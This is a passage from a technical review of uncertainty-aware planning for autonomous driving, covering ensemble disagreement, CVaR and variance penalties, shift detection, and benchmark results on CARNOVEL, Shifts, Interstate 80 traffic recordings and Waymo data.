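|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1.407 | 1.299 | 1.303 |
| Deep imitative model | 1.883 | 1.754 | 1.757 |

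Using five networks instead of one lowered the error by 7–8%, while penalising spread raised it by less than half a percent. On a likelihood-based measure, the penalty helped slightly with behavioural cloning and hurt slightly with the deep imitative model. *Shifts* calls the penalised version "lower quartile", but for normally distributed scores, one standard deviation below the mean is about the 16th percentile. For such scores, the penalised version would rank paths exactly as CVaR does at α of about 0.38, so the result is also weak evidence that a moderate CVaR would make little difference.

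The evidence is weak partly because no car followed the predicted paths. A small change in which path ranks first can matter a great deal to a car that follows it, but hardly affects an error averaged over five paths. The candidates also came from the networks' own predictions, so each was plausible according to at least one network. RIP's gradient search instead looks for any path that raises the score, and can settle on one that scores well because of a network's error. A penalty on disagreement therefore has more errors to correct in that search.

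No later driving test appears to have compared CVaR or a mean-variance objective in RIP with averaging and the worst case. Researchers have continued to use RIP as a baseline. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares it with a planner that identifies what causes the expert's changes in speed, and *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) runs it on CARNOVEL again. Both papers propose new planners instead of new ways to combine RIP's scores.

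More recent papers compare average, worst-case and intermediate rules, but they apply them to possible futures of the traffic, so the comparisons concern outcome uncertainty instead of disagreement between models. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) includes all three as baselines, with CVaR at α = 0.5 as the intermediate one. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), a planner that assumed the worst predicted future throughout was too conservative and collided more often on nuScenes than one that averaged the futures equally. The best results came from a planner that assumed the worst for the first part of the plan and then weighted each future by its probability. It beat both of the rules it combined, which is a reason not to assume that an intermediate rule performs between its extremes. Like the other nuScenes results, this one comes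 from recorded scenes.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) combines CVaR with an ensemble in a driving system, but the ensemble's networks predict the return of a reinforcement learning policy. The paper does not test how to merge several models of an expert.

### Searching for a plan or choosing from a list

The gradient search is slow, so the researchers also tried a fixed list of plans. They took the expert's plans from the training drives, grouped similar ones, and kept the central plan of each group. RIP then scored only these and chose the best. Tigas and colleagues used 128 plans and reported that this was 400 times as fast as gradient search. Filos and colleagues used 64 plans and reported that it was 20 times as fast.

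The two papers' findings conflict on whether the list works in unfamiliar scenes. The workshop paper reported that robust rules with a fixed list produced fewer off-road plans than a single model in unfamiliar towns, though it checked the plans against maps without driving them. The 2020 paper found that the list worked as well as gradient search in familiar scenes but was "not useful" in unfamiliar ones. It used gradient search for all the CARNOVEL results and gives no success rates for the list.

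A likely reason is that all the listed plans came from Town01. If no expert drove around a roundabout there, the list may contain no path with the right curve, and CVaR and mean-variance objectives could not add one. A gradient search can find paths outside the list, but it then depends on the networks' scores being right for paths that were not in their training data.

### Other closed-loop tests

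The CARNOVEL figures are dated. OATomobile runs on CARLA 0.9.6 and was tested with Python 3.5, and the success rates come from small ensembles trained in a single town. They are still useful for comparing rules that share the same networks, but not for estimating how often a current system would fail on a roundabout.

Several other tests also let a policy drive through varied scenes. *PlanRL* (2026) uses two that run in CARLA. The Offline Leaderboard v1 has 76 routes across six towns and specifies the training and test environments, so researchers can measure how well a policy generalises. NoCrash, which dates from 2019, before CARNOVEL, varies the map and the weather. The policies in *PlanRL* receive information that does not depend on the weather, so its results concern navigation in dense traffic. Bench2Drive, which *Validity Learning on Failures* (2024) uses, has 220 short CARLA scenarios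 with difficult traffic behaviour. InterPlan, described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Related Works*, focuses on rare but realistic situations that ordinary datasets miss.

A difficult scenario is unfamiliar only if the policy's training data contained nothing like it. A driver who cuts in sharply may be hard to handle but common in the recordings. An empty roundabout is easy for anyone who has seen one, but it is unfamiliar to a policy trained without roundabouts. CARNOVEL makes this distinction clear by keeping the training town fixed and testing on roads with different shapes. For a policy trained on a company's own recordings, or on data from the same simulator as the test, a benchmark score alone does not show how much of the test was new.

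Other recent work changes what the car sees but keeps the road the same. *The Constant Eye* (2026) introduces navdream, which redraws driving scenes in unfamiliar visual styles, and also reports results on the original images. Comparing the two isolates the effect of appearance, but navdream grades plans for given scenes, so the car's earlier decisions don't affect what it faces later in a drive. Gao and colleagues used closed-loop turns, where earlier decisions do have that effect, and also tested odd positions on ordinary roads, which CARNOVEL did not isolate.

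## Whether disagreement between models reveals an unfamiliar scene

CVaR and mean-variance objectives make a driving policy more cautious only where the models disagree. They could therefore have prevented more of the failures on CARNOVEL's roundabouts only if the models disagreed about the plans there.

Suppose five models trained in a town without roundabouts must score two plans at their first roundabout. Plan F is to drive straight over the central island, and plan G is to drive around it.

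| Plan | Scores under the five models | Average | Lowest | CVaR at α = 0.4 | Average − SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | −5, −6, −6, −6, −7 | −6 | −7 | −6.5 | −6.6 |
| F, if one model scores it low | −2, −2, −2, −3, −11 | −4 | −11 | −7 | −7.5 |
| F, if the models share an error | −1, −2, −2, −2, −3 | −2 | −3 | −2.5 | −2.6 |

If one model gives F a low score, averaging chooses F and sends the car over the island, while the other three rules choose G. If the models share an error, every rule chooses F. Changing α or λ does not help in that case, because F's scores are G's with 4 points added to each, so F always leads by 4 points.

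An exact formula shows how much of the error a variance can reveal. Let $t$ be the plan's true score, $s_k$ the score under model $k$, and $\bar s$ the average of the $K$ scores. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (s_k - t)^2 = (\bar s - t)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (s_k - \bar s)^2.$$

The left side is the models' average squared error. The right side splits it into the squared error of their average and the variance across the ensemble. If F's true score is −12, the average squared error in the last row of the table is 100.4, and the variance accounts for only 0.4 of it.

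Partly shared errors cause much the same problem. Suppose each model's error averages zero and has the same variance, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.9. With five models, the expected variance across the ensemble is 8% of a single model's expected squared error, compared with 80% if the errors were uncorrelated. The share stays below 10% however many models are added.

### Why separately trained models can agree

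The usual argument for ensembles, which *Shifts* repeats, is that each model picks up different accidental patterns in the data, so the effects of these patterns partly cancel out. But the patterns may not differ. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated models give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. Measuring disagreement does not compare a scene with the training data, so engineers have to test whether disagreement grows in unfamiliar scenes.

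Linear models can agree on a scene that never occurred in training. A linear model's prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs, and gradient descent changes the weights only along linear combinations of the training inputs. If a new scene is such a combination, all models that fit the same data exactly make the same prediction for it. If part of the scene is not such a combination, training doesn't affect how the models respond to that part, so they disagree about it only because they started from different random weights.

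*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that this disagreement can be much smaller or much larger than the true model uncertainty, depending on the scale of the starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance on the same data. A penalty weight λ that suits one ensemble may therefore be wrong for another that differs only in the scale of its starting weights.

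In experiments outside driving, models have agreed too much for disagreement to be a reliable sign of unfamiliar inputs. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They still agreed under distribution shift, even though their errors grew.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested ensembles of models that predict how a scene will develop. The correlation between the models' disagreement and their prediction error was 0.678 near situations in the training data, but 0.027 under random actions, which led away from those situations. Combining disagreement with a measure of closeness to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone. The off-road planner EVORA likewise checks how rare the terrain was in training.

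*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) uses an ensemble that predicts what a car will observe next, and notes that a vehicle hidden from view may cause no disagreement between the models. If the visible part of the scene is easy to predict, the models can agree on it while all missing the hidden vehicle.

Larger models may also disagree less. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that the disagreement between the average predictions of several ensembles vanishes as each ensemble grows. If a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, several large networks could agree for the same reason.

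### A warning four seconds before a crash

Filos and colleagues used CARNOVEL to test whether disagreement between models warns of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the method's uncertainty four seconds before impact. For RIP, they measured uncertainty as the variance of a plan's log-likelihood across the networks, and found it useful for detecting crashes. The deep imitative model has only one network, so they used the plan's negative log-likelihood, which is high when the network gives the plan a low likelihood. This signal did not detect crashes.

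One likely reason is that the planner has already searched for a path with a high likelihood, so its chosen plan can score well even in an unfamiliar scene. Likelihood also depends on how uncertain the outcome is. Suppose a network predicts each position with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres on a straight road and 0.5 metres at a junction. The highest possible log-likelihood for a plan of eight positions is then about 26 points lower at the junction, even if both scenes are familiar. If the score drops by the same amount for every network in an ensemble, the variance between their scores does not change.

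The crash-warning result is hard to quantify because the paper presents it as a graph and gives no detection rate in the text. The description covers only scenes that led to a crash, so it does not show how often the variance was equally high on drives that ended safely. The crashes also came from each method's own driving, so the two signals were tested on different scenes.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) found that ensembles detected most failures in simulated driving without false alarms, even with relatively few models. Both tests concern failures, though, which can happen on familiar roads and don't always happen on unfamiliar ones.

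The crash-warning test also gives indirect evidence in favour of using a variance penalty to choose plans. If the networks disagreed strongly about plans that led to crashes, the penalty would have lowered those plans' scores. The evidence is indirect because the test did not check whether a safer plan was available or whether the penalty would have selected it.

### Handing over to an expert

AdaRIP, the adaptive version of RIP by Filos and colleagues, hands over to an expert when the variance of the chosen plan's score exceeds a threshold. The networks then learn from the expert's plan.

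On the CARNOVEL tasks where RIP did worst, the success rate rose with the number of expert demonstrations. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which can respond immediately, whereas a human driver would need time to understand the scene and take control.

The threshold was set on validation data so that the system would miss no more than a chosen share of dangerous scenes. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer of these scenes but calls the expert more often. The limit on missed scenes holds in new settings only if dangerous scenes there produce variances similar to those in the validation data. When the models share an error, plans F and G both have a variance of 0.4, so no threshold can separate them.

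Filos and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. AdaRIP is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new scenes damages what the networks learned from old ones, and it may need many demonstrations. They leave both to future work. They also state that AdaRIP can adapt to any distribution shift, but it adapts only if the variance rises enough to trigger a request for help.

A mean-variance objective would interfere with this alarm because it favours plans with low variance. In the case where one model gives F a low score, a planner that uses the average score chooses F (variance 12.4), while one that subtracts one standard deviation from the average chooses G (variance 0.4). With a variance threshold of 5, only the first planner would call the expert.

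The alarm doesn't need to sound if G is safe. But a search through many plans can also find one on which the models agree by chance, so a threshold that works with averaging may be too high for a mean-variance planner. One solution would be to base the alarm on the plan that averaging would have chosen, even if the car follows a different one.

### Real scenes from other cities

*Shifts* tested detection on a much larger scale, using real driving. The full dataset has 600,000 ten-second scenes from six places, sampled to favour scenes in which Yandex's prediction system made mistakes. The RIP-based systems gave each prediction an uncertainty score, and *Shifts* tested whether these scores could separate the familiar Moscow scenes from the shifted ones.

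The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The main results ranged from 49.2% to 52.8%, so the scores were almost useless for telling shifted scenes from familiar ones.

They were much better at ranking errors. *Shifts* replaced predictions with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain predictions, and measured the average error after each replacement. The table gives this error averaged over the whole process, for a test set that combines familiar and shifted scenes. The last column gives the expected value for replacements in random order, which is half the original error.

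| Network | Number of networks | ROC-AUC for shift | Remaining error, most uncertain first (m) | Remaining error, random order (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 52.8% | 0.293 | 0.582 |
| Behavioural cloning | 5 | 52.1% | 0.258 | 0.541 |
| Deep imitative model | 1 | 51.8% | 0.458 | 0.809 |
| Deep imitative model | 5 | 50.9% | 0.411 | 0.745 |

Ranking by uncertainty reduced the remaining error, compared with random order, by 52% with five behavioural cloning networks and by 50% with one. For the deep imitative model, the reductions were 45% with five networks and 43% with one. Disagreement between networks therefore added little to the ability to rank errors, most of which came from likelihoods available from a single network.

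This is partly due to the uncertainty score. *Shifts* averages the log-likelihoods of the predicted paths and negates the result, so its score is more like the signal that failed in Filos and colleagues' crash-warning test than the variance, which worked.

In the version that ranks paths by the average minus one standard deviation, disagreement also raises the uncertainty score. With five behavioural cloning networks, this changed the ROC-AUC from 52.1% to 51.4%, and with five deep imitative models from 50.9% to 51.2%. Results across all versions ranged from 46.7% to 54.5%, with the highest from ensembles that also used dropout. This is weak evidence about disagreement alone, because the average may vary so much between scenes that it hides any effect of the standard deviation.

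A weather-forecasting task in the same paper does separate the two kinds of uncertainty. An ensemble of ten decision-tree models predicted temperatures, and the shifted test data came from snowy and polar climates absent from the training data. Total variance, which includes outcome uncertainty, detected the shift with a ROC-AUC of 66.0%. The variance of the models' predicted means, which measures only their disagreement, reached 78.3%. With neural networks, the improvement was smaller, from 65.0% to 68.8%. For both kinds of model, total variance was better at identifying inaccurate predictions. A detector of unfamiliar scenes should therefore leave out outcome uncertainty, but a system that has to anticipate errors should include it.

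### How both driving results can hold

CARNOVEL and *Shifts* differ in what counts as unfamiliar. A CARNOVEL roundabout has a shape that the networks never encountered in training. In *Shifts*, every scene from Tel Aviv counts as shifted, even if it shows a car following a straight road much like one in Moscow. Its baseline networks received a bird's-eye image of the map and the moving objects instead of camera pictures, so snow could affect their input only through how the vehicles moved. For five behavioural cloning networks, the average error rose by 26% on the shifted test scenes, from 1.03 to 1.30 metres, so the shift was moderate.

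A detector can also succeed on a small number of scenes and still have a ROC-AUC near 50%. Suppose only 5% of the shifted scenes are truly strange, and a detector scores all of these higher than any familiar scene. If it cannot distinguish the other 95% from familiar ones, its ROC-AUC is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 50%, or 52.5%. That is close to the results in *Shifts*, although the paper does not show that this happened. *Shifts* itself suggests that outcome uncertainty was high in both familiar and shifted scenes.

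The tasks also differ. Filos and colleagues used the variance to predict crashes of the car following the plan, while *Shifts* used its score to identify where a recording came from. Disagreement could warn of some crashes without identifying the city. A handover system needs to flag a dangerous roundabout, but it does no harm if it fails to flag an ordinary street in a new city.

### Detecting shift without an ensemble

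*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) detects the same shift much better without comparing models. Its method starts from an existing network that predicts where vehicles will go, and trains an extra output module to predict the later half of each vehicle's observed path from the earlier half. The later half is already known when the car needs a warning, so the system can measure the module's error immediately. It then computes the gradient of that error with respect to the inputs to the module's last layer, which measures how strongly a small change in those inputs would affect the error, and uses the gradient's size as the warning signal.

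On *Shifts*, the method achieved a ROC-AUC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method it was compared with and 50.9–52.8% for the RIP baselines. The prediction error alone gave only 51.0%, so the improvement came from using the gradient. This shows that the data contained a detectable shift that the RIP scores did not capture. But even at 71%, an ordinary scene gets a higher score than a shifted one in 29% of random pairs, so a detector based on the method would either miss many shifted scenes or raise many false alarms.

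De Vita and colleagues also tested their method as a crash warning in a simple driving simulator. They trained the detector on 10,000 safe drives and tested it on 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 that ended in a collision, using the signal one second before impact. The ROC-AUC was 96.1% at intersections and 95.8% on roundabouts, compared with 67.9% and 91.1% for isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data. However, the driving policy had trained on each type of road, so these were failures on familiar road layouts. One second is also much less warning than the four seconds in Filos and colleagues' test, and too little for a human to take over.

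Results were less reliable on Argoverse, another set of recorded drives. De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data and then tried to detect them. They report ROC-AUCs of 70.3% to 79.2%, but the results varied more between runs, and the unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones. They attribute this reversal to unstable training after removing so much data. The reversal would be a serious problem in use, because an engineer cannot set a threshold without knowing whether an unfamiliar scene will raise or lower the signal.

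*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) instead looks for a lasting change in prediction errors. At a snow-covered junction, for example, the error in each frame may be small, but the errors can accumulate as other drivers react to the conditions. Such a monitor does not need models to disagree, but it does need enough errors to detect the change, so it may be too late for a danger the car meets within the first second.

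These signals describe a scene or the recent behaviour of traffic, so they cannot rank the car's candidate plans as an ensemble can. A planner could respond to a warning by lowering α or raising λ, but that would not help it choose between plans F and G when the models share an error. Slowing down or handing over control would be more useful, because neither depends on the models scoring the better plan higher.

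### Controlled shifts in the Waymo data

A shift can make predictions worse without making collisions more likely. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) show this in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* with about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's recorded driving. They split the same scenes between training and testing in several ways, each time holding out about 15% for the final test, and trained five prediction models on each split.

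The table shows how the models' results on the held-out scenes differed from their results on validation scenes similar to the training data. Final error is the distance between the true final position and the closest of six predictions. A collision means that a predicted path came within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path.

| Held-out scenes | Change in final error | Change in collision rate |
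|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Many road users irrelevant to the car, removed before testing | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| High risk to the car | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

Of the three deliberate shifts, the high-risk scenes increased final error the least, but they were the only ones that made collisions more common. The unusual layouts were mostly long, straight roads with few crossings, which differed from the training scenes but left less opportunity for collisions. An alarm that correctly detected these layouts as unfamiliar could make the car more cautious where the predictions were slightly less likely to lead to a collision.

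Navarro and colleagues measured how much predictions worsen under a shift, not whether a detector can recognise it. Their data splits would still make a good test of ensemble disagreement, because they separate unfamiliar roads from dangerous traffic within the same recordings. *Shifts* instead groups scenes by place and weather, so a single ROC-AUC for the whole set cannot show which kinds of change a detector misses.

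## Driving experiments with a variance penalty

A variance penalty can make driving safer even if disagreement is low in many unfamiliar scenes, as long as it is high where the vehicle would otherwise crash. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) tested such a penalty on a small quadrotor and a one-tenth-scale car. Both vehicles learned about obstacles by colliding with them, and the penalty was meant to keep the early collisions slow.

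### Slowing down where collisions are hard to predict

The planner chooses from a fixed list of action sequences, which for the car are 49 curved paths at various steering angles and speeds. A neural network takes the camera image and one of these sequences and outputs a number $f$. The logistic function $L(y) = 1/(1+e^{-y})$ then converts $f$ into a probability of collision. Five networks, each trained on its own resample of the data and run with dropout, give a range of values for $f$. The planner adds their spread to their average before converting the result:

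$$\tilde P = L\big(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda\,\mathrm{SD}(f)\big).$$

The order matters because the logistic function is almost flat where the probability is close to 0 or 1. Networks can disagree widely about $f$ there and still give nearly the same probability, so the spread of the probabilities could be small despite the disagreement.

With signs reversed so that higher is better, the score of a plan is

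$$-\,C_{\text{task}} \;-\; w\,v^2\,\tilde P,$$

where $C_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the plan is from the desired speed, $v$ is the vehicle's speed and $w$ is the weight given to collisions. Suppose the average $f$ is −4, which corresponds to a collision probability of 1.8%. If the networks agree, a car with a target of 1.2 metres per second and $w = 5$ does best at its full target speed. If their standard deviation is 3 and λ = 1, the estimated probability rises to 27%. Assuming the same outputs at every speed, the best speed then falls to about 0.37 metres per second.

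Among plans with the same speed and task cost, this score gives the same ranking as the standard-deviation form applied to $-f$. It therefore has the same monotonicity problem, and the estimated risk can rise when one network becomes much more confident that a plan is safe.

Kahn and colleagues tested whether a penalty like this works just by making the vehicle slower everywhere. In a simulated quadrotor task, they replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made flight no safer. A constant of 100 did, but the quadrotor then performed its task much worse than with a suitable uncertainty penalty. The standard deviation must therefore have carried some information about where collisions were likely. Raising $w$ without the uncertainty term did not reduce collisions either, probably because when the network wrongly predicts almost no risk, multiplying that prediction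 by a larger $w$ still gives a small number.

The results on real vehicles are less clear. With λ = 2, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions over five training runs, especially at high speed, but it did not perform as well as the version without the penalty. With λ = 1, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, and both versions eventually completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision. Kahn and colleagues trained each version of the car only twice, for about 15 minutes of driving each time, so the 13% difference could be due to chance.

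These experiments count crashes during learning, when almost everything is unfamiliar and each collision adds useful data, so they do not show how a trained vehicle would handle a new kind of obstacle. They also reveal a drawback of penalising uncertainty during learning, since a vehicle that avoids uncertain situations may never collect the data that would make it more confident. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the quadrotor's weaker performance came either from this lack of exploration or from uncertainty estimates that were too high.

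### Training a policy on predicted traffic

Henaff and colleagues had only recordings of traffic to train on, so their car could not learn from collisions. The Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) program made the recordings, which are 45 minutes of video from cameras above Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area. They contain 5,596 car paths, split into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

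The method first trains a traffic model, which predicts the next state of the road from the previous 20 states and the car's action. Training the policy then starts from a recorded moment. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and the policy acts again on that prediction, for $T$ steps. The program computes a score for the whole sequence and adjusts the policy in the direction that raises it, leaving the model unchanged. With signs reversed again, the score is

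$$-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[C(\hat s_{t+i}) + \lambda\,U(\hat s_{t+i})\Big].$$

Here $\hat s$ is a predicted state. The driving cost $C$ combines closeness to other cars with overlap with the lane markings, and the overlap is weighted by 0.2. The penalty $U$ starts as the variance across the dropout runs described earlier. This variance measures uncertainty about the predicted state, not about the score.

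The traffic model also receives a random input that represents what other drivers might do. All the dropout versions receive the same random input, so $U$ measures model uncertainty and leaves out most of the outcome uncertainty. This matters on a busy highway, where a penalty on total variance would be high almost everywhere.

Before applying the penalty, Henaff and colleagues replace $U$ with

$$\left[\frac{U - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right]_+,$$

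where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its average and usual spread on the training data for predictions $i$ steps ahead. The policy therefore pays nothing for an ordinary amount of uncertainty. Above that level, the penalty is severe. They set λ to 0.5, so a prediction whose uncertainty is three spreads above average costs 1.5 points. The two parts of the driving cost each lie between 0 and 1, so the predicted driving cost at a single step can never exceed 1.2.

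### Results on Interstate 80

In the closed-loop test, the policy controlled one car while all the others replayed their recorded paths. A drive succeeded if the car reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road. The table compares a deterministic traffic model, which predicts a single future, with a stochastic one, which uses the random input. The ± figures come from training with three random seeds.

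| Policy | Traffic model | Successful drives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | None | 100 |
| Constant speed and direction | None | 16.2 |
| Imitation of one action at a time | None | 7.3 ± 4.1 |
| Driving cost only | Deterministic | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Driving cost only | Stochastic | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Driving cost and penalty | Deterministic | 69.1 ± 1.6 |
| Driving cost and penalty | Stochastic | 71.8 ± 1.0 |
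| Driving cost and penalty | Stochastic, with extra training to respond to actions | **74.8** ± 3.0 |

The policies trained without the penalty did worse than a car that never steered or braked. To find out why, Henaff and colleagues compared the model's predictions for one policy of each kind. The model predicted a driving cost of 0.05 for the unpenalised policy and 0.13 for the penalised one, so the unpenalised policy looked better even though it always failed. It had learned to exploit the model's errors, and the model's uncertainty was 1,081 for this policy, compared with 0.4 for the penalised one.

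This is strong evidence that a variance penalty can prevent such exploitation, because the penalty is the only difference between the deterministic model's 0% and 69% results. However, the paper reports results for only one positive value of λ, so it does not show how sensitive the result is to λ.

Henaff and colleagues also kept a policy near its data without a variance penalty, by training it to match the recorded human path over several predicted steps. With the deterministic model, this policy succeeded on 63.7% of drives, only about 5 points below the penalised policy. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from staying close to recorded situations. The penalty has the advantage of not needing recordings of good driving, because the driving cost defines the goal.

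A further experiment shows an error that the penalty did not prevent. The penalised policy succeeded on 72.1% of drives when it practised with randomly drawn inputs for the other drivers' behaviour, but on 30.8% when it practised with inputs inferred from the recordings. Henaff and colleagues suggest that the inferred inputs already contained some effects of the recorded driver's actions, so the model responded too little to the policy's actions. If all the dropout versions share this fault, the variance between them does not reveal it.

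### Why this does not test recovery on a new road

The test cars drove on the same stretch of highway, during the same 45 minutes, as the training cars, so the distribution shift comes from the policy's own actions. The results do not show how the policy would drive at a roundabout or even on a different highway.

A more basic reason to doubt that the method would help on a new kind of road is that the penalty acts only during training. The finished policy is an ordinary network that outputs acceleration and steering without checking any uncertainty. If the car entered a roundabout, the policy would choose an action as usual, however uncertain the traffic model's predictions were. Kahn and colleagues' planner and robust imitative planning both compute disagreement while the vehicle is moving, so they can at least respond to a scene that nobody anticipated.

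The replayed traffic also makes the absolute success rates hard to interpret, because a recorded car does not brake if the tested car merges in front of it. Sobal, Canziani and colleagues (2022), in *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving*, measured the effect by letting learned policies control the other cars. The crash rate of Henaff and colleagues' method was 25.2% with replayed traffic and 5.7% or 9.5% with reactive traffic, depending on which policy drove the other cars. More than half of the original crashes may therefore be due to the replay, although learned drivers may not react as people do.

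Sobal and colleagues also changed the traffic model to calculate the tested car's own motion from standard equations instead of predicting it with the network. This lowered the crash rate from 25.2% to 15.1% in replayed traffic, and to about 1% in reactive traffic. Where the physics is known, removing a source of model error can work better than using a penalty to steer the policy away from it.

### An independent comparison and a small test of shift

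Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues (2021), in *UMBRELLA*, tested Henaff and colleagues' method on the same highway data, and it succeeded on 70% of drives. A car that took no action succeeded on 27%, compared with 16% in the original paper, so the two test set-ups probably differed somewhat. Their own planner, UMBRELLA, reached 60% without a variance penalty. It instead stays near the data by sampling actions close to those of an imitation policy.

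They also found that the penalised policy scored higher than the recorded humans on a reward based on Henaff and colleagues' driving cost, averaging 1.78 against 1.46, although the policy failed on 30% of drives and the humans on none. No uncertainty penalty can fix this, because a policy can stay near its data and score well while driving worse than a person if the score does not measure good driving.

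The pessimistic version of UMBRELLA uses only the plans generated by the ensemble member with the lowest total predicted return. This is closer to a worst-case objective than to a variance penalty, but Diehl and colleagues tested it in both familiar scenes and scenes with shifted starting conditions. The task was a left turn across traffic at a busy junction in the CARLA simulator.

| Planner | Familiar scenes: success | Shifted scenes: success |
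|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UMBRELLA | **63%** | 43% |
| Pessimistic UMBRELLA | 50% | **53%** |

Pessimism hurt in familiar scenes and helped in shifted ones, the pattern one would hope for from a cautious planner. But each figure comes from only 30 scenarios. The differences amount to four drives in the familiar scenes and three in the shifted ones, and each is about the size of its standard error or smaller. Both tests also used the same junction, so the shift was milder than a road layout new to the models would have been.

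### Unseen levels in simple games

A game can generate thousands of new levels, which makes it easier to test how agents behave in unfamiliar settings. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of levels and counted how often they fell into lava on new ones. The dangers looked the same in training and testing, but their positions changed.

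In the first game, an agent had to cross a five-by-five grid to reach a goal. A standard agent still stepped into lava on some new levels after training on 1,000 others. Averaging the action values of nine separately trained networks reduced these failures. In one example, stepping into lava had the highest value in a single network but not in the average of all nine.

The improvement did not carry over to CoinRun, a harder game in which the agent jumps over lava. Five agents combined by majority vote or by averaging their action probabilities fell about as often as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing is the reason. On the grid, the fatal step leads straight into the lava, but in CoinRun the agent lands in the lava several steps after it jumps and cannot change course in the air.

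None of these agents subtracted a variance penalty when choosing actions. Kenton and colleagues used the spread only to predict falls, with a warning signal of the form $a\mu + b\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the five agents' estimates of future reward. For agents trained on ten levels, including $\sigma$ improved predictions of a fall one step ahead. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead and with agents trained on more levels. A warning one step ahead could come when the agent is already in the air, so even an accurate warning may be useless for choosing a safer action.

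### Penalties and bonuses in recent work

Later methods for learning from recordings, of which MOPO (2020) is a standard example, often subtract λ times an uncertainty estimate from the reward at each simulated step. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that the variance of an ensemble can mix model and outcome uncertainty, and that researchers have interpreted such penalties as covering either or both.

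*Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity in a system for controlling mixed traffic. The system measures only how much the ensemble members' mean predictions differ, which by the law of total variance is the part of the predictive variance due to model uncertainty. It uses this measure to limit how much the policy learns from unreliable predictions.

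*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found the same pattern as Henaff and colleagues' diagnostic, but with a simulated legged robot. Without a penalty, the policy achieved a higher reward in the learned model but visited more uncertain states. Raising λ lowered the reward in the learned model but brought it closer to the reward in the simulator.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-agent Uncertainty-Aware Pessimistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* that explicit uncertainty estimates from neural networks are subjective and can be wrong. They instead train each vehicle's policy against the worst traffic model that is consistent with the data. This removes λ, but someone must still decide how far a model can depart from the data and still count as consistent. They do not name MOPO among the competing methods, so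 their comparison does not settle whether the worst-case approach drives better than a variance penalty.

Other driving work rewards uncertainty instead of penalizing it. In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) train a policy in CARLA, rewarding it only for seeking situations where an ensemble's predictions disagree. They then freeze the policy, test it in new towns, and report that this training made it more robust there. *ExploreVLA* (2026) gives a bonus to plans whose visual consequences are hard for its model to predict, but only if the plans also score well on a driving measure that includes safety.

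The two approaches are compatible because they apply to different stages of learning. In a simulator, a bonus leads the car to data that can correct its model. Henaff and colleagues used fixed recordings, so their model could not be corrected this way, and a car on a public road may not get another chance after a bad choice.

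## Driving experiments with conditional value at risk

CVaR averages the worst cases, so the risks it protects against depend on what an experiment treats as a case. In driving research, the cases can be variants of a simulator, the predictions of an ensemble, levels of grip on the ground ahead, or possible movements of other road users. Simulator variants and ensembles represent model uncertainty, so CVaR over them can make a car more careful in an unfamiliar scene. Grip and other road users' movements are mostly outcome uncertainty, and CVaR over them helps only if the model predicts them correctly.

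*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) applies CVaR across simulators. It varies the physical properties of a simulated robot, such as its mass and the friction of the ground, and runs the policy in each variant. It then updates the policy using only the runs with the lowest returns. This prepares the policy for a robot whose properties differ from the designer's best guess, as long as they fall within the simulated range. The tests used simulated legged robots, not cars.

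### Taking the tail over an ensemble

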